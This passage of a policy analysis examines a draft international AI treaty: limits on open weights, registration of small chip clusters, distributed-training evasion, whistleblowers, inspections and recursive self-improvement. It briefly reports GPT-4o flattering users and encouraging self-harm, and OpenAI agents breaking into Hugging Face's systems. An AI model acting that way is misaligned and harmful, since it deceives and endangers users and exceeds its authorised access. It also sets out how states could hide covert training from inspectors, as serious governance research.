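A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download. A hosting site can delete the files, which makes a model harder to find, but people who have already downloaded it can keep using, changing and sharing their copies.

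A condition on new releases doesn't affect Kimi K2 and the other open models that already exist. Developers can't filter a model's pre-training data after they have trained it. They could publish a version with a safeguard like TAR, but a state would use the original, unprotected version.

The condition's effect depends on the treaty's other rules. If a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on new models keeps them weaker than the best old ones, states will keep using the old ones as base models, and the condition will have little effect for years. If developers may keep publishing stronger models, the condition will cover the models that matter most, but a mistaken release will also do more harm. A safeguard that passes every test at release must also resist methods that people invent later, because the developer can't repair copies that others hold.

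### Hosted access instead of weights

Developers could avoid this problem by keeping the weights and letting people use the model over the internet. They could then check who their customers are, filter dangerous exchanges and withdraw the model if necessary. Customers could not train it themselves, although a developer might offer to fine-tune it for them under supervision. Customers could still transfer some of the model's capabilities to other models by training them on its answers (distillation).

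This would be a real loss to openness. Casper and colleagues credit open weights with spreading research and power more widely. They cite the release of DeepSeek-R1, which let outside researchers study the safety of a model close to the best available. With hosted access, those researchers would need the developer's permission and could usually see only the outputs. Customers would also have to send their data to the host, which a hospital or ministry might be unable to do.

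States without their own leading models would lose the most if hosted access replaced open release. At present, they can download a leading model, adapt it to their languages and keep running it whatever happens abroad. With hosted access alone, they would depend on foreign companies, whose governments could read the traffic or cut off the service. These states also have the least capacity for covert post-training. Hosted access would do little to stop the United States and China, which have the most capacity, from post-training a model in secret, because developers there hold the weights of strong closed models.

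Casper and colleagues discuss several arrangements between hosting and full release, mainly as temporary steps that let developers watch for problems before they publish the weights. A developer can give selected users early access, or let customers run most of the model while keeping part of it on a server. Splitting the model makes it slower, because the two parts have to exchange data for every token, and a customer may be able to reconstruct the missing part if it is small. A developer can also lock a model to particular secure chips, which would be expensive for poorer users. Encryption could in principle let people run a model without being able to read its weights, but current systems can handle only tens of millions of parameters, and Kimi K2 has more than 10,000 times as many.

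None of these is yet a practical substitute for open weights, so a treaty that ended open release would have to rely on hosting. To win over states that now use open models, the treaty would probably have to guarantee them access that no single government could withdraw.

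## Treaty rules beyond the monitoring of large data centres

Neither filtered models nor hosted access would stop a state that already has a strong model's weights and chips that inspectors don't know about. To address this gap, MIRI's draft treaty requires owners to register even small clusters, restricts research on training methods and protects people who report violations.

### Registering small clusters

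Within 120 days of the treaty's start, each country would have to find every "covered chip cluster" on its territory and move it into a declared, monitored facility. The original text defines this as any set of AI chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over a network. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would qualify. Since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, few individuals would break the rule by accident.

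The rule makes keeping a hidden cluster a violation, whatever it is used for. If inspectors find 100 unregistered H100s, they don't have to show that anyone trained a model on them. This helps greatly against covert post-training, because inspectors could otherwise struggle to tell training from inference or to obtain the new weights.

Authorities still have to find the chips, which Scher and colleagues expect to be easy for clusters of 100,000 chips and perhaps quite difficult for clusters below 100. They call their own 16-chip threshold "likely to be challenging". They would have authorities register clusters above 10,000 chips on the first day, but allow two years for those between 16 and 100. The table gives their ratings of the methods one country could use to check another.

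| Method | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring electricity use | Very useful | – | – | – |
| Satellite and aerial images | Very useful | Somewhat | – | – |
| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat |
| Sales and supply records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Watching the black market | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
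| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |

These ratings are judgements, and the one for supply records looks generous. Scher and colleagues themselves think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even the lower figure would be enough for 1,000 hidden clusters of 100 chips.

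### The simulation and the memory limit

The original definition already forbade owners to link several small clusters and train one model on all of them. But an owner whose cluster is below the threshold can deny that it belongs to a larger network. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated how serious this gap is. The simulation covers pre-training at many sites, each too small to register, connected by ordinary internet lines for up to two years. It discounts the total compute for the losses involved:

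$$C_{\text{quality}} = C_{\text{total}} \times \eta \times \chi.$$

Here η is the share of the compute that is still useful after the work is split up, and χ is a further reduction factor for training a model that is too small for the compute used. For example, if η is 0.5 and χ is 0.8, 10²⁵ FLOP produces a model only as good as 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would in one data centre.

Rahman found that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold without registering a cluster. The hardware would cost from under $2 million for 10²⁴ FLOP to $3.8 billion for 10²⁶ FLOP.

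The exact costs are uncertain because Rahman extrapolated far beyond existing results. The largest published run of this type used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and the main efficiency estimates come from models with up to 16 billion parameters, trained as up to 16 linked copies. The simulation also assumes that the developer never runs out of good data. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the precise values doubtful above 10²⁶ FLOP.

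In response, MIRI amended the definition in April 2026. A cluster now also needs registration if it has more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. Sixteen H100s have this much. Some chips have more memory relative to their speed than the H100, so under the old rule an unregistered cluster could have had over three times as much. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the change nearly doubles an evader's costs and requires five times as many sites. Rahman's later paper gives the same increase in sites but puts the extra cost at about 50% for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A standard eight-chip server, with 640 GB, would remain exempt.

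The simulation did not cover post-training, which Rahman considers easier to spread over many sites. A state might not need to spread it at all, since a run at MIRI's post-training cap can fit at one site. The memory limit still helps in that case because it cuts the largest model that an unregistered cluster can train from 240 billion parameters to roughly 91 billion, which would exclude Kimi K2 and, narrowly, gpt-oss-120b. But that figure assumes training every weight, and LoRA needs less memory. The limit also does not constrain a state that is willing to break the registration rule by hiding a larger cluster.

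Rahman's paper contains a less welcome result for the 16-chip threshold. A training run can be too long to be worthwhile, because a rival who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money will overtake it. The longest sensible run is

$$T = \frac{1}{g_H + g_S + g_I},$$

where the three rates are the yearly growth of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending, each expressed as the natural logarithm of the yearly factor. At today's rates, T is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that under MIRI's treaty hardware would improve by 6% a year, software by 50% and spending by 3%, which raises T to about two years. A year of RL on 16 H100s would make little sense today, but it could be worthwhile under a treaty that had slowed everyone else down.

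### Approved methods and restricted research

The treaty's list of approved techniques for declared runs above 10²² FLOP would apply to post-training as well as pre-training, because the draft includes RL algorithms and ways of selecting or generating data among the methods used to create advanced models.

Without the list, an RL method five times as efficient would let a lawful run at 10²³ FLOP achieve what used to take 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The list also helps inspectors detect forbidden research, because an unfamiliar method in a declared run is evidence that somebody has been developing new methods.

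Because a state with a hidden cluster won't submit its code to anyone, the draft also restricts research that produces better methods. The restrictions cover research that would make general-purpose training much more effective, let developers train outside monitored facilities, or improve AI chips. The treaty's technical body would classify each kind of restricted research as banned or allowed under monitoring, and states could not fund, publish or teach the banned kind.

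These rules can't withdraw what is already public, such as the training recipe and software behind INTELLECT-3. At best, they would stop covert post-training from becoming much more efficient than it was when the treaty began.

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher and colleagues (2026) list 28 ways to check compliance, including search warrants and reviews of training code, and warn that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable. According to the paper, whether such checks can work depends on how much compute researchers need to test ideas, how few experts can advance the field, and how soon AI will do the research itself. The shortage of experts currently helps inspectors, but automated research would leave them fewer people to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are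 critical, so inspectors could interview many of them and track where they work.

That shortage does less to prevent covert post-training, because a team following a published method doesn't need a new idea or one of those few hundred people. Scher and colleagues concede that even some original research might involve only a few people and ordinary hardware.

The restriction on research would hinder science considerably. Researchers could still apply AI to drug discovery, climate models or robotics, but a better way to train a medical model may also work for a general one, and someone would have to decide whether to allow it. New methods for making models safer could face the same problem, since many also change the weights. The technical body could approve them, but only after a review. Scher and colleagues call research restrictions "normally a bad idea" and accept that this one may have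 to be broad within AI, although they hope it will do negligible damage in other fields.

They point to American nuclear law, under which information about weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even in private hands. It is still unsettled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government went to court to stop *The Progressive* from publishing how the hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A gentler precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 helped keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work.

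### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

The main verification proposals of 2025 differ in how much they rely on people. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, including whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. They argue that states could use these three soonest because they need little new technology. But they say it is unclear how effective the three would be, since that depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal those people are and how well they lie.

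Harack and colleagues put more trust in hardware that both sides have checked. They say that information one state gathers without another's cooperation is "of limited use" for verifying rules on computation, although satellites and spies can reveal the broad pattern of the other state's investments in chips and power. The UN science brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) likewise calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify. Of these proposals, MIRI's draft depends most on human evidence for small clusters, as the table of methods shows.

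How much a whistleblower programme can achieve depends heavily on the size of the secret. If m people know about a run, and each independently has a probability q of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is

$$P = 1-(1-q)^m.$$

If q is 2%, the probability of exposure is 99.8% for a project known to 300 people, but only 33% for one known to 20. If careful vetting cut q to 0.5%, these probabilities would fall to 78% and 10%. These values of q are invented, but they show why evidence that works well against a large secret data centre may fail against a small post-training team. MIRI argued in its announcement of the memory limit that an illegal network would need technicians at tens of thousands of sites, some of whom would talk. Inspectors would not have this help in detecting a run at a single site.

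To raise q, the draft protects anyone who reports a hidden cluster or forbidden training in good faith, along with their families, and voids contracts that would silence them. Other countries would offer them asylum. Scher and colleagues also consider paying informants, but worry that governments would see this as bribing citizens to defect. Rahman is more enthusiastic about payment and cites the American securities regulator, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent papers calls whistleblower protection an easy first step because it requires no technical research.

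MIRI's researchers disagree about how well whistleblowing would work against a government. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful for international checks at every size of cluster. But Rahman rates them as highly effective against private groups and of low effectiveness against states, because a programme run by one country cannot easily reach insiders in another. Asylum and international reporting channels would reduce that problem, but an engineer in a closed military facility would still take a great risk by using them. Rahman's lower rating for states therefore seems more accurate. Rahman rates no countermeasure above medium effectiveness against a state.

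### Challenge inspections and traces of use

Tips are more useful if inspectors can follow them up. Under the draft, a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision to inspect it, and officials may search people and vehicles that leave in the meantime. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. If 1,000 buildings in a country could house 100 chips and only one did, 20 random inspections would have a 2% chance of including it, so inspectors would need good information about where to look.

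A bigger weakness is that the inspection needs the consensus of the governing council, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection on their own territory. MIRI's announcement describes random inspections by council members as a safeguard, but the draft requires both credible information and consensus. A veto would at least look suspicious. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, or presume that it indicates a more serious one, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. Adding either rule to the draft, or denying a country a vote on its own case, would make the inspections far more credible.

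Using the trained model may also leave evidence. Outsiders discovered which model Composer 2 was based on because references to the base model had remained visible. A state that used a covertly improved model in a public service would run a similar risk. If it kept the model for a few secret tasks, other states might see only unusually good cyber operations or research.

Such results are weak evidence, since better prompting could also explain them. But the draft lets the technical body test models from declared training runs, so inspectors would have a baseline for comparison. If performance far exceeded what those models could do, even with good prompts and tools, other states would have grounds to demand an explanation.

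### Intrusion, secrecy and false accusations

Rules that cover small clusters and individual researchers also give governments new ways to watch their citizens. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that officials could abuse the power to track researchers and monitor training. They reply that superintelligence controlled by a handful of people would be a greater threat to freedom, and that narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control could limit abuse. Their reply is reasonable for someone who already fears superintelligence, but less persuasive to anyone who thinks the danger is remote, because the surveillance would begin at once.

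Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse improved lie detectors in interviews. Their proposal protects privacy mainly by limiting verification to large-scale computing, which a treaty can't do if it is meant to find small training runs.

Governments also have secrets that inspectors might expose. Many military and intelligence computers would exceed the 16-chip threshold without doing any AI work. The draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, with more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors, and would require inspectors to pass on only what concerns the treaty. Scher and colleagues admit that other states may see this as unfair. These exceptions would also give a state a reason to put its covert training where inspectors have the least access. Intelligence agencies may also keep the evidence behind an accusation secret, because it could reveal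 a source. For Baker and colleagues, one drawback of intelligence is that third parties find it hard to verify.

This makes false accusations difficult to refute. The draft gives an accused country 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to answer it, after which the council can examine the case and request more information. These short deadlines are meant to settle disputes before any state acts alone. But the draft also permits sabotage or military strikes as a last resort, on "credible evidence" that a state is trying to develop superintelligence, and in an emergency a state need not try sanctions first. The council reviews such an action for necessity and proportion, but by then the accused country's data centre may already have been destroyed.

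The risk of error is greatest for the smallest clusters. A university with three forgotten eight-chip servers in one building would break the same registration rule as a secret state laboratory. The draft requires protective action to be proportionate, so the sensible response to such a small cluster is to register and audit it. Stronger measures should require independent evidence of forbidden training, even though this gives up part of the advantage of making possession an offence.

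## Whether the advantage lasts when every state has the same base model

How much a missed violation matters depends partly on how long the resulting lead lasts. A covertly trained model gives a state a durable strategic edge if the lead is large, rivals cannot soon match it, and the state has time to use it.

The two conditions about time can be combined. Counting from the day the model is ready, a rival has to notice the violation, decide what to do, and then match the model or cancel its benefits some other way. The edge lasts long enough if

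$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{match}} > t_{\text{use}},$$

where t_use is the time the state needs to turn its lead into a lasting gain. If the state needs 60 days and the rival takes 10 to decide and 30 to match, the rival has 20 days to notice. If the state needs only 30 days, the rival must notice 10 days before the model is finished.

The size of the lead depends on the task. RL raised R1-Zero's score in competition mathematics fivefold, while fine-tuning barely improved gpt-oss in cybersecurity, and researchers still disagree about whether RL can give a model abilities that its base model lacks. A rival can also narrow the gap lawfully by giving the same base model better prompts and tools and more attempts. The cheating state also needs enough chips to run its improved model at scale, and its hidden chips alone might not be enough.

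### How quickly competitors catch up

If two states start from Kimi K2, neither has an advantage in pre-training. A rival that suspects a violation can post-train the same weights using the same published recipes, and this may not take long. R1-Zero's training took about eight days, and Prime Intellect spent two months on INTELLECT-3, including trial runs. If the base model also limits how far post-training can go, extra months of secret training will add little, and the rival will reach about the same level.

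New post-training methods have also spread quickly. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. But DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, appeared four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, although it did not catch up completely.

Several groups have measured how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. AISI ran its own cyber tests, and The Decoder reports an estimate by Lyptus Research. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer figure for cyber, based on GLM-5.3.

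| Estimate | Skill | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 |
| Lyptus Research | Offensive cyber | 5.7 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

The four-month figure favors open models, because Epoch AI counts an earlier closed model as matched unless it is significantly better than the open one. Requiring the open model to have the higher score lengthens the lag to six months. Even six months may be too short, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and companies don't always release their best closed models. The average gap in capability was 8 ECI points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

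AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, matched the best closed models of February on short cyber tasks and one from November 2025 on long simulated attacks. In 2025, open models had lagged closed ones by 6 to 10 months. But AISI says its result does not predict whether open models will match the jump in capability in April, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capability.

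Open models have caught up less on the hardest cyber tasks. The Decoder reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2% on the exploit test where Kimi K3 scored 32%, and suggests that distillation may explain the difference. If so, a developer that copies other companies' models may catch up least in the skills those companies restrict.

### Why a treaty could lengthen the lag

All these lags come from open competition, in which every developer is already trying to catch up. Developers can study the leaders' products, train on their outputs and hire their staff, and they know that the leaders' results are possible. Some then publish their own weights. Z.ai, for example, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for only two weeks of safety tests before publishing them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

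A treaty removes most of these advantages. A compliant rival trains nothing above the limits and restricts its own research. It cannot learn from a secret model's answers, and it may not know that the model exists. The rival starts to catch up only once it suspects something, so the lag has no natural end. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If one of two equally capable states cheated on a treaty, the one that complied would begin to fall behind at once, though a small hidden project would probably advance more slowly than a whole company.

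Once the rival decides to respond, it could move faster than the table suggests, because it would not have to pre-train a new model and could use far more chips than the cheating state had risked hiding. With a team ready, two or three months seems possible.

The rival would still lack the cheating state's training tasks, graders and data, which the state would keep secret even though Prime Intellect published its own collection. In a specialised field, writing thousands of good tasks could easily take longer than training on them. A government that had obeyed research restrictions for years might also have few people left with recent experience.

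The rival also has to decide whether to break the treaty itself, withdraw from it, or ask the other parties to stop the violation. If its evidence comes from a secret source, persuading the other parties could take longer than repeating the training. A rival that wants to respond quickly therefore has to settle much of this in advance.

### A one-off advantage in cyber operations

A state can gain a lasting benefit from a short lead. Suppose a state secretly trains a permitted model to find and exploit software flaws, and uses it in a single campaign to copy documents and gain access to a rival's networks. The model may be out of date within months, but the state keeps the documents, and it keeps the access until somebody discovers it.

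The rival can repair its software before it suspects anything, because it does not need to know who might attack. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser, according to Anthropic. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. It then sent the fixes to hundreds of millions of users. A treaty that leaves existing models in use would allow this work to continue.

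Defenders can also get more out of a permitted model without training it. In the Lyptus tests, raising GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million tokens to ten million increased the length of the tasks it could handle from 3.1 to 10.5 hours of a human expert's time. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes a dramatic change in Mozilla's security work over a few months to both more capable models and better techniques for steering them. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

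That optimism is easier to accept for a browser than for everything else a state might attack. Mozilla has a skilled security team, and it had access to one of the strongest models in the world. Under a treaty the attacker would have the stronger model, and defenders would have only the permitted ones. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a similar objection from Papadatos of the organisation SaferAI, that a ransomware group can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. (The same article gives a counterexample, in which the model-hosting company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.)

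Even after a fix is published, users remain vulnerable until they install it. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. This makes a lead of days or weeks valuable, but any state can download GLM-5.3, so the covert model's advantage is limited to what it can do beyond GLM-5.3.

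The timing is difficult for inspectors. If the campaign takes 14 days, and the rival needs 7 days to decide and 60 to train an equivalent model, the rival would have to notice the cheating 53 days before the cheating state's model was ready in order to match it before the campaign ended. An eight-day run like R1-Zero's would not have started by then. Matching the model therefore would not stop a quick campaign, and it would not by itself recover what the state had taken. If the rival could instead close the most important flaws in 10 days, after the same 7 days to decide, it would need to notice only 3 days before the model was ready.

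Inspectors can prevent the campaign altogether only if they stop the run before it finishes. On the earlier estimates, a run at MIRI's post-training cap would take about 12 days on 1,000 H100s at 10% utilisation. The draft treaty gives an accused state up to six and a half days to acknowledge and answer a concern, and another day to open the site. If these steps happened in sequence and took the full time allowed, inspectors would have four or five days to notice the run, minus the time the council needs to agree on an inspection.

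Few of the methods in the earlier sections work that quickly at an undeclared site, though continuous monitoring might at a declared one. A whistleblower could give more warning, because the state would probably spend months preparing tasks and trial runs. For cyber operations, though, a treaty is safer if states also keep repairing their most important systems while it is in force, without waiting for a warning.

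### An advantage in AI research

A state could extend its lead by using its model to speed up AI research. It would use the model to find better training methods, train a better model with them, and then repeat the process. If each round brought a larger gain than the last, a rival that started late might never catch up.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this would happen. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up even if nobody adds more staff, chips or other outside inputs. In simplified notation, their condition is

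$$r \times u \times s > 1.$$

The term r is the percentage improvement in algorithmic efficiency that eventually follows from 1% more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, because efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year. The term s is the number of ECI points a model gains when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7, and they estimate it at 6.5. The least certain term is u, the proportional increase in research effort that one more ECI point brings. With these values of r and s, the condition holds if u is above about 15%.

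Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if replacing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points that Claude models had gained since February 2025, this comes to 9% per point, which makes the product in the formula about 0.6. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the gain per point is rising, so the latest models may be closer to the threshold than the average suggests.

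In a July note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call this calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

Evidence that the feedback is getting stronger comes mostly from the companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When the company compared AI and human decisions about what to do next in research, Mythos Preview's were better 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. A chart from OpenAI, reproduced by Willison (2026), shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Lines of code and spending show heavy and growing use, but they are poor measures of scientific progress.

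In a direct test, however, AI models made only small contributions, according to The Decoder. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model. People had already made 82 improvements and achieved a 33-fold speed-up, and each further 1% had taken them roughly 16 hours of work, so the easy gains had probably gone. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare research agents to robots that pick the apples within their reach and leave the higher ones.

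Cunningham and colleagues describe how this can produce a growth spurt that soon ends. If half the cost of training comes from a process that AI can improve and half from one that it can't, AI can at most halve the total cost. They think such spurts are likely, especially in work that a program can check, but that progress in that work may not carry over to broader abilities. Researchers may also run short of data or of chips for experiments.

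A covert project would reach these limits sooner than a large company. It has few chips for experiments, and methods that work best in large training runs would help it less. But Cunningham and colleagues note that researchers may have found mostly large-scale methods because they kept using more compute, and a team short of chips might look for different ones. A secret team also works alone. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds, in a mathematical model, that sharing improvements can make progress self-amplifying across a group of organisations even when it is not self-amplifying within any one of them.

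But a state whose rivals are standing still can build a lasting lead without a self-sustaining acceleration. If each ECI point raises research effort by 9%, a covert model 8 points better than the permitted ones, which is the average gap between open and closed models, would roughly double its owner's research effort. Even slow progress would then add to the lead each year.

How long the rival could wait depends partly on its larger stock of chips. Suppose that the state has 1,000 hidden chips and the rival has 100,000 declared ones. If the treaty broke down, the rival could use its hundredfold advantage in compute to overtake, as long as the state's methods were less than 100 times as efficient. If the state improves its methods by a factor A each year, it cancels that advantage after

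$$t = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln A}\ \text{years}.$$

The last column of the table allows the rival six months to decide, prepare and train.

| Yearly improvement (A) | Time until the advantage in chips is gone | Latest time to notice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (historical estimate for pre-training) | 4.2 years | 3.7 years |
| 10 | 2 years | 18 months |
| 27 (three times as fast as 3) | 17 months | 11 months |
| 1,000 | 8 months | 2 months |

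A small hidden team would probably fall short of the historical rate, which a whole industry achieved, unless AI did much of the team's work. Even in open competition, a large acceleration may be unlikely. Cunningham and colleagues cite forecasts from 2025 in which the median expert saw a 20% chance that effective compute, which combines chips and better methods, would grow three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of accurate forecasts) put the chance at 8%.

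The table also assumes that chips and better methods are interchangeable and that the state does not use its lead earlier, for instance in cyberattacks. If the state did, the shorter deadlines for a cyber campaign would apply.

On these assumptions, inspectors would have enough time in every row if they could find a research project within about two months. Two months is far longer than the few days they have in the cyber case. Monthly inspections and regular interviews with researchers would be frequent enough if they reached the project at all. Inspectors shouldn't wait for signs of unusually fast progress, because *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* also finds that a system can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible.

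Under a treaty like MIRI's, overtaking the cheating state would be a poor remedy, since both states would then be racing towards the superintelligence that the treaty is meant to prevent. The rival would do better to spend those months finding the project and having it shut down.
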